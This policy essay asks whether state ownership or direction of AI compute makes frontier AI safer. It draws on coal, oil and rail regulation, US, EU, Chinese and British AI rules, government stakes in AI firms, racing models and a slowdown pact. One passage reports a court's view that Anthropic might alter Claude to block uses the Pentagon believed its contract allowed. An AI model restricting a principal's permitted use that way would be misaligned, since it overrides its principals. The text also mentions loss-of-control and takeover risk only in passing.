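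China also abolished its coal ministry in 1998 and soon afterwards created a national mine safety inspectorate. Its regional offices reported to Beijing, which made inspectors less dependent on local officials who wanted coal. Safety also began to affect officials' careers. Shi and Xi found in *Race to Safety* that coal deaths in one Chinese city tended to rise and fall with deaths in other cities of the same province, where officials compete for the same promotions. The link stopped at provincial borders and did not weaken with distance, so local geology probably does not explain it, though province-wide safety campaigns could explain some of it.

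Wright gives the state much of the credit for the speed and size of the improvement, but notes that economic development, the labour market and the industry's finances also helped. The state used its power to close mines, inspect them and punish officials. Only the forced sales to state companies depended on state ownership, and a government could in principle have made the owners sell to large private companies instead.

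The improvement remains vulnerable to pressure for more coal. Hou reported in 2023 that some provinces had pressed producers to secure supplies, that many mines were running near full capacity despite lax safety standards, and that some small pits had changed their legal status but operated much as before. On 22 May 2026 a gas explosion at the Liushenyu mine in Shanxi killed at least 82 people, according to Global Times' *Three local emergency management officials placed under investigation* (2026). It was the deadliest mine accident in more than a decade. *In China's coal country, party chief called to account* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the county's Communist Party chief had inspected the mine a few months earlier. The party chief and the local officials responsible for safety enforcement then came under investigation. Harsh personal penalties can make officials take safety seriously, but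 they do not teach inspectors to recognise a dangerous mine.

### Would concentration make AI safer?

State-led concentration would help less with frontier AI than it did with coal. In coal, the state had to close 80,000 small mines before it could find the dangerous ones, whereas five hyperscalers already own most of the world's AI compute.

A government could still move training to fewer sites with better security, which would make theft harder and inspection easier. But while a large coal mine is safer mainly because it can afford better equipment, a large cluster can also train more dangerous models. Coal regulators could also judge their policies by counting deaths, but AI regulators cannot do this for a catastrophe that has never happened.

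### The four industries compared

| Industry | Owner | Regulator's position | Visibility | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Norwegian oil since 1972 | State company alongside private ones | Outside the company, with a body for safety alone since 2004 | Regulator can read safety plans at any time and publishes investigations | 123 deaths in 1980, then few deaths on platforms but some serious near misses |
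| American offshore drilling to 2010 | Private companies | Inside the agency that sold leases and collected revenue | Regulator lacked the expertise to spot dangers, but a public inquiry exposed them afterwards | Deepwater Horizon |
| Chinese high-speed rail to 2013 | The railway ministry | Inside the same ministry | Ministry withheld information, and the cabinet published a late report | Wenzhou crash, then a rapid slowdown |
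| Chinese coal since about 2000 | Mostly large state companies after closures and mergers | National inspectorate outside the companies, alongside local officials who also want coal | Official death counts, with some manipulation | Deaths per tonne down by about 99%, with occasional disasters |

These cases cannot show how much ownership or independence matters. Researchers know about Deepwater Horizon and Wenzhou because they were disasters, and an agency with the same conflict of interest but better luck would have attracted much less attention. Governments also tend to reform a regulator just after its worst failure, when accidents would probably have become rarer even without the reform.

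One case can still disprove a sweeping claim. Norway's regulator has investigated and criticised a state company, so public ownership does not make enforcement impossible. Private companies drilled for oil in the Gulf of Mexico, yet their regulator had conflicting duties, so private ownership does not prevent that problem. China's coal mines became much safer while the state was taking control of more of them, even though it also wanted more coal.

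## Are the governments that build compute tightening or loosening their safety rules?

They are loosening rules mostly on everyday uses of AI, such as hiring, and tightening them mostly on models that could help with cyberattacks or other large-scale harm. In 2025 the US government tried to stop states from regulating AI, and the EU began to postpone parts of its AI Act, while both increased their support for data centres. In 2026 the US government started restricting the most capable models without cutting that support, and the EU gained its powers over frontier developers on schedule.

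In nuclear energy and offshore oil, regulators often did badly when they or their superiors also had to promote the industry. The United States, the EU, China and Britain all have some version of this conflict in AI.

| | Who promotes the build-out | Who polices frontier AI | Who is in charge of both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Commerce Department (exports, equity stakes) and Energy Department (land) | Commerce Department (export controls, model testing) and the NSA (classified tests) | The president |
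| EU | A Commission department, DG CONNECT, with EuroHPC JU | The AI Office, part of DG CONNECT | One commissioner |
| China | The planning commission, the industry ministry and state telecoms firms | The internet regulator (CAC) and the police ministry | The Communist Party leadership |
| Britain | The technology department | The AI Security Institute, part of the same department, which can test models but not block them | One minister |

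### Washington's campaign against state laws

In July 2025 President Trump sped up permits for data centres and told the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI systems, from chips to software. By November the department was asking companies how to run the export programme, according to CSET (2025). The Energy Department had also announced plans to build nine supercomputers with technology companies. The largest for AI, Solstice, will have 100,000 Nvidia chips, the minimum for a European gigafactory.

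Over the same months, the White House and its allies in Congress tried to override state AI laws. In 2025, 38 states adopted about 100 AI measures, according to the Congressional Progressive Caucus (2025), a group of left-wing Democrats. The first attempt to override such laws was a ten-year pause attached to a budget bill. Its backers cut the pause to five years, but the Senate still removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Congress Again Drops Bid to Block State AI Laws*. The second attempt, through the annual defence bill, had the support of the White House's AI chief and a powerful coalition of technology companies. It failed in December, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

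Supporters of a pause on state rules argued that it would help the federal government's finances. S&P Global (2025) reported an industry group's estimate that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion, through cheaper purchases and higher tax revenue from an AI productivity boom. The figure comes from an interested party and depends on the boom happening. But it shows that a government can have a financial reason to want looser rules without owning any part of the industry.

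After Congress refused, Trump signed Executive Order 14365 in December 2025. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states. It also told the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and, as far as federal law allowed, to withhold some broadband funding from states with such laws. A government can therefore use conditions on public money to weaken AI rules as well as to strengthen them.

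The order could not cancel any state law by itself. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* explains that the Commerce Department must refer a law to the Justice Department, which must then sue and win in court. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* says this was apparently the first federal attempt to strike down a state AI law since the order. Colorado's law covers discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so the government's first target had little to do with catastrophic risk, unlike California's SB 53.

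Congressional proposals to override state laws have also become much narrower. A bipartisan draft in June 2026 would have overridden state laws on model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of that draft in July, would have overridden only new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*. None of the three main bills now before Congress overrides stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Any new attempt to override those laws will have to pass a Congress that Democrats will control from January.

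### One department as exporter, shareholder and regulator

All three bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which already tests models through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and runs export controls. But the department also promotes AI exports and arranges many of the government's investments in companies.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave the regulator little protection from the rest of the department, much less than France's nuclear commissioners have. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the commerce secretary would have appointed the head of the new office without a Senate vote. Every other under secretary of commerce is nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The difference may have been a drafting quirk, the essay suggests, but it would have made the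 regulator dependent on the cabinet member responsible for selling American AI abroad.

Recent events show how weak CAISI's position is. After Trump's June order on voluntary testing, officials told the centre to stop its own similar work while they implemented the order, according to the news site Semafor. Trump then put the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, in charge of the export controls on Anthropic's models, and CAISI's director joined the talks with the company.

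Those controls are also the best evidence against the simple view that a department that promotes AI will be reluctant to restrict it. The department that promotes AI exports cut foreigners off from one of America's most advanced models, at a high cost to an American company. The Institute for Law & AI criticises the government for scrambling to respond and giving the company no due process, but neither fault suggests that officials were reluctant to act.

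### Should the government own part of an AI company?

The US government has become a shareholder in many companies since 2025. The Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* counts 30 announced investments worth $26.7 billion, 17 of them involving the Commerce Department. The best known is a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel, which the government got in exchange for grants. Intel's shares have since risen roughly fourfold. Plaintiffs in a lawsuit argue that the government needed permission from Congress to become a part-owner.

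OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake in AI companies to Trump in early 2025. NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants* reported that by June 2026 officials had held preliminary talks about companies voluntarily giving the government shares, with the returns perhaps going to households. Anthropic was not taking part. In early July, Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5%. Altman wanted other developers to do the same, but Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6* noted that none had shown interest.

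Senator Bernie Sanders wants ten times as much. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* describes his bill, which would require every company with AI revenue of at least $200 million a year to transfer half of its AI business, in voting shares, to a fund. Seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund. The bill also covers data centres and computing infrastructure, so it would make the government half-owner of most American AI compute. Sanders's office values the fund at $7 trillion, and a 5% annual payout would be about $1,000 for each American.

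Sanders, quoted in American Action Forum's *AI*, argues that votes and board seats would let the government "block decisions that hurt our citizens". These powers could be very useful for safety, because a director can ask about a training run before it starts, and a shareholder with half the votes can refuse to approve it without proving in court that the company broke a rule. SiliconANGLE (2026) suggested that even a smaller stake might help the White House regulate the laboratories' research more actively.

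Critics worry about what the government would do with its votes. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told NOTUS that "the government would be a shareholder and a regulator at the same time" and might enforce safety rules less strictly to protect its investment. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* makes a similar point with the example of a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company, which would be worth $60 billion. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, adds that companies could use their government-appointed directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

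Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different kinds of stake. Suppose evaluators recommend delaying a model, and the delay would cut its developer's value by $100 billion.

| Type of stake | Government's loss from the delay | Government's power to impose it as a shareholder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5%, as OpenAI discussed | $5 billion | Little, because other shareholders could outvote it |
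| 10% on Intel's terms | $10 billion | Almost none, because it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters |
| 50% with votes, as Sanders proposes | $50 billion | Could block most decisions |
| A "golden share", as in US Steel | None | Could veto any decision that the agreement lists |

The government took its golden share in US Steel in 2025, when it approved the company's sale to Japan's Nippon Steel. The share lets it veto some plant closures and other decisions but pays it nothing. A golden share in an AI developer could include a veto over releases or large training runs, and would give the government control without a financial reason to want growth. Intel's terms would be a poor model for AI safety because they give the government a financial reason to want growth without control.

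The losses in the table are small for a government that collects about $5 trillion a year, so political pride may affect officials more. Trump has boasted about the Intel investment, and on the CFR podcast Sebastian Mallaby recalled a New York Times report that Lutnick had called technology executives to ask them to consider Intel as a supplier. An official who has promoted a company this way would find it awkward to announce that its product was dangerous. Sanders's dividend could make voters reluctant too, because they would receive less if AI companies grew more slowly.

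These talks do not appear to have led to a government stake in a frontier developer. Microsoft and Meta executives rejected the idea in June, Semafor reported, and several senators were sceptical. Congress would have to create a fund to hold the shares and decide who ran it, according to the American Action Forum. Trump's adviser David Sacks has also objected that a later Democratic government would inherit whatever power the shares gave.

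### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department has used its position as a customer to demand fewer restrictions on how it uses AI. Anthropic's contracts banned the use of its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree, and the company refused, according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that summarises the court record.

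Hegseth then formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk, and the department ordered it removed from military systems within 180 days. The label also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws, and the courts disagreed. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Lin noted the Pentagon had kept seeking work with Anthropic after calling it a danger. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one. According to Huamani's *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic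 would alter Claude to block uses the Pentagon believed its contract allowed. The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude unless Anthropic wins a further review.

The government's position has some merit. Anthropic's limits were contract terms that a private company chose, and an elected government can fairly say that Congress and the courts should decide what the military may do. The Cairo Review describes the dispute as one over who sets the boundary between safe and strategically necessary use. The Pentagon also did not ask Anthropic to skip any safety tests.

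Even so, other developers now know that they can lose all their defence business for keeping a restriction the military dislikes. The government had this power without owning any of Anthropic's shares or chips. If it had also supplied the company's compute, it could have threatened to stop Anthropic from training models.

### The European Commission's two jobs

In the EU, the European Commission's Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CONNECT) leads the gigafactory policy and also contains the AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models and enforces the AI Act on frontier developers. The same commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, is responsible for both. If a European company such as Mistral trained a dangerous model in a gigafactory, officials in the department that had helped to pay for the site would have to recommend restricting the model.

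The AI Act does provide an outside check. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model it thinks poses a systemic risk. The office has to consider the alert but does not have to act on it.

The Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 set out the gigafactory programme and also promised to look for ways to simplify the Act. In early July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both general-purpose models and "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. The next day, a Commission spokesperson ruled out any pause. In November, however, the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest. Rules for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices would move from August 2027 to August 2028. The European Parliament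 and member governments backed those dates in spring 2026.

The Commission's main explanation was that European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards companies needed to comply. The standards were indeed very late. The Commission was also under pressure from European companies, from an official report that blamed regulation for Europe's weak growth, and from Trump, who had threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

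The delays barely changed the rules for frontier models. Developers' duties began in August 2025, as planned, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. The November proposal would also enlarge the AI Office's role by letting it supervise many products that companies build on their own general-purpose models. The frontier rules apply to the models that gigafactories exist to train, so the Commission would have had most reason to weaken these rules if it had wanted to protect its gigafactory programme from regulation.

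### Who builds and who polices in China

China divides the work among more bodies. The planning commission shares responsibility for the national computing network with the National Data Administration, which it oversees. The Ministry of Public Security works alongside the CAC, investigating cybercrime and inspecting network security.

The Party leadership expects all these bodies to serve growth as well as security, so their roles overlap. Even the CAC contributed to the 2023 compute plan. The Cairo Review describes the official doctrine as "coordinating development and security", which treats innovation and control as a single task.

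China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, covers AI development and safety in the same article. Under that article, the state will support AI research and promote the construction of computing power and training data. It will also improve ethical norms, strengthen risk monitoring and assessment, and supervise AI safety. The article does not define a dangerous model, set a compute threshold or say which agency should do the monitoring.

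Other amendments strengthened the law's penalties, raising the maximum fine for a company whose security failures have especially serious consequences from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million). The EU could fine a developer with $50 billion of revenue a thousand times as much. But a Chinese company probably fears a fine less than losing permission to operate.

The main official document on catastrophic risk, the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 of September 2025, is voluntary. It covers loss of control over AI and the spread of knowledge about biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. The CAC's most prominent recent project, rules for chatbots that imitate human companions, addresses emotional dependence and the protection of children. Neither those rules nor the amended law requires developers to test a model for catastrophic abilities before training or using it. The cabinet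 included a comprehensive AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it from the 2025 plan.

China's government could impose such a duty more easily than Washington could. The Cairo Review suggests that it has held back partly because China's best developers are private companies that depend on scarce engineers and the freedom to experiment. A heavy-handed state could drive those engineers away and lose the advantage it hoped to control.

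### Britain's missing bill

Britain's technology department offers data-centre developers faster planning and power connections in "AI growth zones", runs the country's public AI computers, and contains the AI Security Institute. The institute has more expertise in testing frontier models than almost any other public body, but it relies on developers' cooperation. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models in its 2024 manifesto, but the government has since repeatedly put off the bill that would introduce them.

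In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It kept the institute's work on weapons and cyberattacks and added a team on criminal misuse. Like the US and the EU, the UK made everyday harms a lower priority but kept its focus on the gravest risks.

### Why the rules changed

State ownership does little to explain which governments are tightening or loosening their safety rules. The US government owned no part of any frontier developer in 2025, when it tried hardest to stop US states from regulating AI. China, where the state has the largest role in building compute, raised its penalties. Governments that want an industry to grow may regulate it lightly whether or not they own it.

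Support for data centres cannot explain the change in American policy either, because that support continued throughout. A better explanation is that officials were frightened when Anthropic revealed in April 2026 that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding security flaws. Within months, the same administration had arranged early government testing, restricted two models and negotiated the September accord. It had not become keener on regulation in general. The Justice Department joined the Colorado case in the same month that Mythos appeared.

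Lobbying had mixed results. Companies won delays in Europe and helped shorten the testing period in Trump's June order, but they twice failed to get Congress to override state laws and failed to pause the EU's frontier rules. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* had already concluded in December 2025 that the industry was losing the argument over state laws. Companies may succeed more often when the harm is familiar and spread over many people than when officials fear a single disaster.

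Competition with other countries can push governments to loosen or tighten safety rules. Trump argued that a "patchwork" of state rules would make the United States less competitive, and European leaders said much the same about the AI Act. But a government that fears a rival also has reason to require stricter security and testing, because it wants to keep that rival from stealing or misusing its best models. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds signs of agreement on a modest rule that frontier developers should publish safety frameworks and follow them, even though the federal government opposes state regulation.

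These explanations are hard to separate, because only a few governments are involved and many of the changes came within two years. No AI regulator is yet known to have spared a developer because its own department had money in the project. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, and companies are still bidding to build the first gigafactories.

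## Does state direction slow the race or speed it up?

State direction probably slows racing between companies in the same country and speeds up racing between countries. A government that controls its country's frontier developers can make them all pause at once, while rival companies struggle to agree on a pause themselves and may break antitrust law if they do. But foreign governments tend to see a state-backed build-out as a military project and respond with one of their own. In theory, the net effect could be to slow the race or speed it up, and the events of 2025 and 2026 don't show which is happening.

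Companies race mainly for customers, investors and staff, while states race for power over each other, usually by pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a state in such a race avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rival's. The US government did both in 2025. It tried to stop American states from regulating AI, and in April it banned exports to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits, as The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* recounts. It has since relaxed its export policy, and by June 2026 it had agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to Chinese customers, though Bloomberg reported that shipments had not begun.

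### How the racing model works

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of developers who trade safety for speed. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ. Each team then chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

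A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. How much skill matters is measured by µ. A weak team can win by skipping precautions when µ is small, but skipping them gains a team very little when µ is large.

Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *se* to the team, so it gains ε*se*/µ from the cut. But the team had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes disaster more likely by ε, for an expected loss of ε/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at a safety level of *s* = µ/(*en*).

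Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for this case and two others are:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(*en*) |
| Its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − µ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] |
| Everyone's capability | ∆/*e*, where ∆ is the winner's lead over the second team | 1 − µ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] |

Safety cannot rise above 1, so the risk formulas apply only while µ is fairly small. When µ is above *en*, for example, teams that know nothing about anyone's capability take every precaution, and the risk is zero. If teams know everyone's capability and µ is larger than *e*, the risk formula has an extra term, (µ − *e*)^(*n*+1)/[*e*(*n* + 1)µ^*n*].

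The paper's charts compare two teams with five, at enmities of 1 and 0.5. With µ = 1, the formulas give these risks:

| What each team knows | Five teams, enmity 1 | Two teams, enmity 1 | Five teams, enmity 0.5 | Two teams, enmity 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 80% | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 83% | 67% | 72% | 56% |
| Everyone's capability | 83% | 67% | 67% | 42% |

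Fewer teams and less enmity between them each reduce the risk. Teams' knowledge of each other's progress increases it, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take risks, while one that knows it is far ahead can be careful.

Merging teams can slightly raise the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. At µ = 5 and enmity 0.5, going from five teams to two raises the risk from 1.3% to 3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams.

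### Fewer teams, more enmity

State consolidation may leave fewer teams with more enmity between them. If five developers with an enmity of 0.5 become two national projects with an enmity of 1, the risk in the table falls from 60% to 50% when teams know nothing about capability, and from 72% to 67% when they know only their own. When they know everyone's, the risk stays at 67%.

A smaller merger could increase the risk. When no team's capability is known, the risk depends only on *e* × *n*, so halving the number of teams while doubling their enmity leaves it unchanged. For example, it is 50% for both four teams at 0.5 and two teams at 1. When everyone's capability is known, the same merger raises the risk from 61% to 67%. That may be the more realistic case today, because developers advertise what their models can do. A secret national project would reveal less, but Armstrong and colleagues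 note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements.

Nobody can measure enmity on this scale, so the percentages only illustrate how the forces combine. The model gives every pair of teams the same enmity, but American developers probably mind losing to each other much less than losing to China. Merging them would therefore remove the mildest rivalries and leave the most dangerous one.

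### Should there be one national project?

Full consolidation would put all of a country's frontier development into one project. In 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. In Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and colleagues conclude that the effects of centralising are very unclear, but guess that it would do more harm than good.

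Forethought expects a single project to reduce racing between Western developers, though perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still compete, and a regulator could restrain separate companies without merging them. Competition also gives companies reasons to examine each other's models, publish safety research and sell safer products. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and reports that those companies then took more interest. Amodei is not a neutral judge of Anthropic's influence, but if companies do influence each other this way, a single project would lose that benefit.

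The effect of state direction on the race with China depends mainly on the size of the American lead. Pooling all Western compute in one project could speed up the United States and give it more time to pause later. But China might centralise too, try harder to steal the project's models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the project's chip supply. The project might also be more bureaucratic and less inventive. And a government that had created it to beat China would find it politically difficult to stop just before reaching its goal, even with a comfortable lead.

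Forethought objects mainly that a single project would concentrate power. A small group close to the president would control the most capable AI, with no competitor able to expose its abuses or offer the public an alternative. The group could promise to share access and accept oversight but might break those promises once it was powerful enough.

The case for centralising is strongest if attempts to regulate private companies fail. Each additional developer adds another chance of a catastrophic mistake. If five developers each had an independent 5% chance of losing control of a model, the chance that at least one would do so would be 23%, against 5% for a single project. Developers use similar methods, so their risks are not independent and the gap would be smaller. A single project could also have the government's best security, which would protect its lead from theft. If China lacked the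 chips to respond, that lead would grow, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a developer with a large enough lead can take every precaution. Some supporters even welcome the bureaucracy of a government project, since slower progress would leave more time for safety research.

These arguments depend on a government using its lead to be careful. Some of the benefits are available without a merger. Forethought suggests that a central body could approve the training of any significantly more capable model while several companies kept developing AI. That would need a law rather than state ownership.

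### Is the race a trap?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a national race for superintelligence defeats itself. They start from its supporters' assumption that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, rivals would have good reason to attack that state's data centres before it finished building the system. Losing control of the system would endanger the state that built it as well as everyone else, and even a controlled system could give a few officials enough power to end democracy at home.

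They conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it believed the other would. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one state:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State holds back | 10 | 0 |
| State races | 2 | 1 |

(Their own table prints the 0 and the 2 the other way round, but their explanation requires this order.)

Suppose a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* to the state, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman therefore think that even very imperfect inspections could prevent a race.

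But another example in the same paper implies that a state would need much more trust. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence instead, which it considers just as bad. It therefore races, and would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would not build it.

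The disagreement is about how much a state values racing while its rival holds back. Katzke and Futerman's table gives that outcome only 2 out of 10, because the racer still risks war and loss of control. At a value of 9, the state would hold back only if it were more than 50% sure that its rival would too. At 12, it would race however much it trusted its rival. American officials who promise to win the race evidently rate victory higher than Katzke and Futerman do.

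Fear of a catastrophe might not stop countries from racing. In the model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), competitors race no matter how large the shared disaster might be. A country that holds back would still suffer if its rival's AI caused the disaster, so it gains little safety by letting the rival go first.

### What happened when companies tried to slow down

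On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together. OpenAI's Sam Altman, SpaceXAI's Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four paying users of these companies' chatbots sued all four companies in federal court in California, seeking to represent subscribers across the country. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports their claim that the agreement would reduce the value of paid subscriptions.

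The plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements, as Stan (2026) points out in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. These included a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, according to Huamani (2026) in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The plaintiffs object to competitors privately agreeing to slow down, but accept that each company may slow down by itself and do not object to government regulation.

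Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. Trump rejected the calls for regulation, although he signed the voluntary accord with the companies later that month. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more rules and an exemption. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that the administration called their request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors.

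The legal danger may be smaller than the companies fear. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues that they already have several lawful ways to cooperate on safety (*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asks its contributors whether existing law can already recognise genuine safety cooperation or whether companies that agree to slow down need special protection. No court appears to have ruled on the lawsuit yet, but even a weak case could make company lawyers nervous about the next joint announcement.

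A state that owned the laboratories could order a slowdown without asking competitors to agree. A state that didn't own them could do the same by passing a law, since companies that obey a common rule are not making a private deal. The lawsuit is therefore good evidence that a joint slowdown needs the government's help, but it gives no particular reason for the government to own the data centres.

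### Six weeks that bought two or three days

At the end of November, Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had then delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that Anthropic wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

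The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants a much longer slowdown, was less impressed. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports the group's median estimates of this delay and of two waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to help develop the next one. The group stresses that some of these estimates are very uncertain.

| Measure | Estimated effect |
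| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2–3 days later |
| A 14-day waiting period for each new model, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later |
| A 60–90 day waiting period, which Amodei wants in law | About 2 months later for AI research, and 3.5–5 months for nearly all office work |

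Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is slightly too low. The effect is small largely because Anthropic's research continues while the training run waits. A state laboratory that postponed one run in the same way might also gain only a few days. The estimates for waiting periods assume they last throughout the period of rapid progress, and the longest one generously assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

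These numbers support slowing every developer at once, and restricting research as well as training. A government has an advantage here because it can bind Anthropic's competitors. But an American law would leave China free to continue, even if every American company obeyed it. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe would require slowing down for many years, far longer than that lead, and therefore wants an agreement with China.

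### How each build-out looks from abroad

American officials have made such an agreement harder by comparing data centres to weapons projects. When the U.S. Department of Energy announced four federal sites for AI data centres, energy secretary Chris Wright called the plan a step towards "the next Manhattan Project", according to the department. The original was a secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The new sites are mostly commercial property deals, but Chinese officials are unlikely to ignore the comparison, especially as several of the sites have a history of nuclear work.

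The Cairo Review's essay on nationalisation describes how Chinese and American analysts misread the ties between state and industry in each other's countries. Chinese analysts cite Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency, and the Pentagon's attempt to override the company's limits on military use, as proof that American laboratories serve the state. American analysts often assume that China's private laboratories are effectively nationalised. The essay finds no evidence that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in China's military industry, although outsiders would struggle to find such evidence if it existed.

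Rival governments can see even a safety measure as mobilisation. The Cairo Review expects Beijing to see the June restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 as further evidence that American laboratories are part of a national-security system. The restrictions may have raised enmity abroad even if they made Americans safer.

China's plan for a national computing network also looks like preparation for a long contest. It reportedly requires domestic suppliers to provide at least 80% of the technology, a rule that Constantin (2026) describes in *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* as squeezing out the American chipmakers Nvidia and AMD. This could slow China down in the short term, since Chinese factories may not make enough chips to meet the plan's 2028 target, as James (2026) notes in *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*. If the factories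 eventually make enough, Washington will have much less to withhold or to offer in a negotiation.

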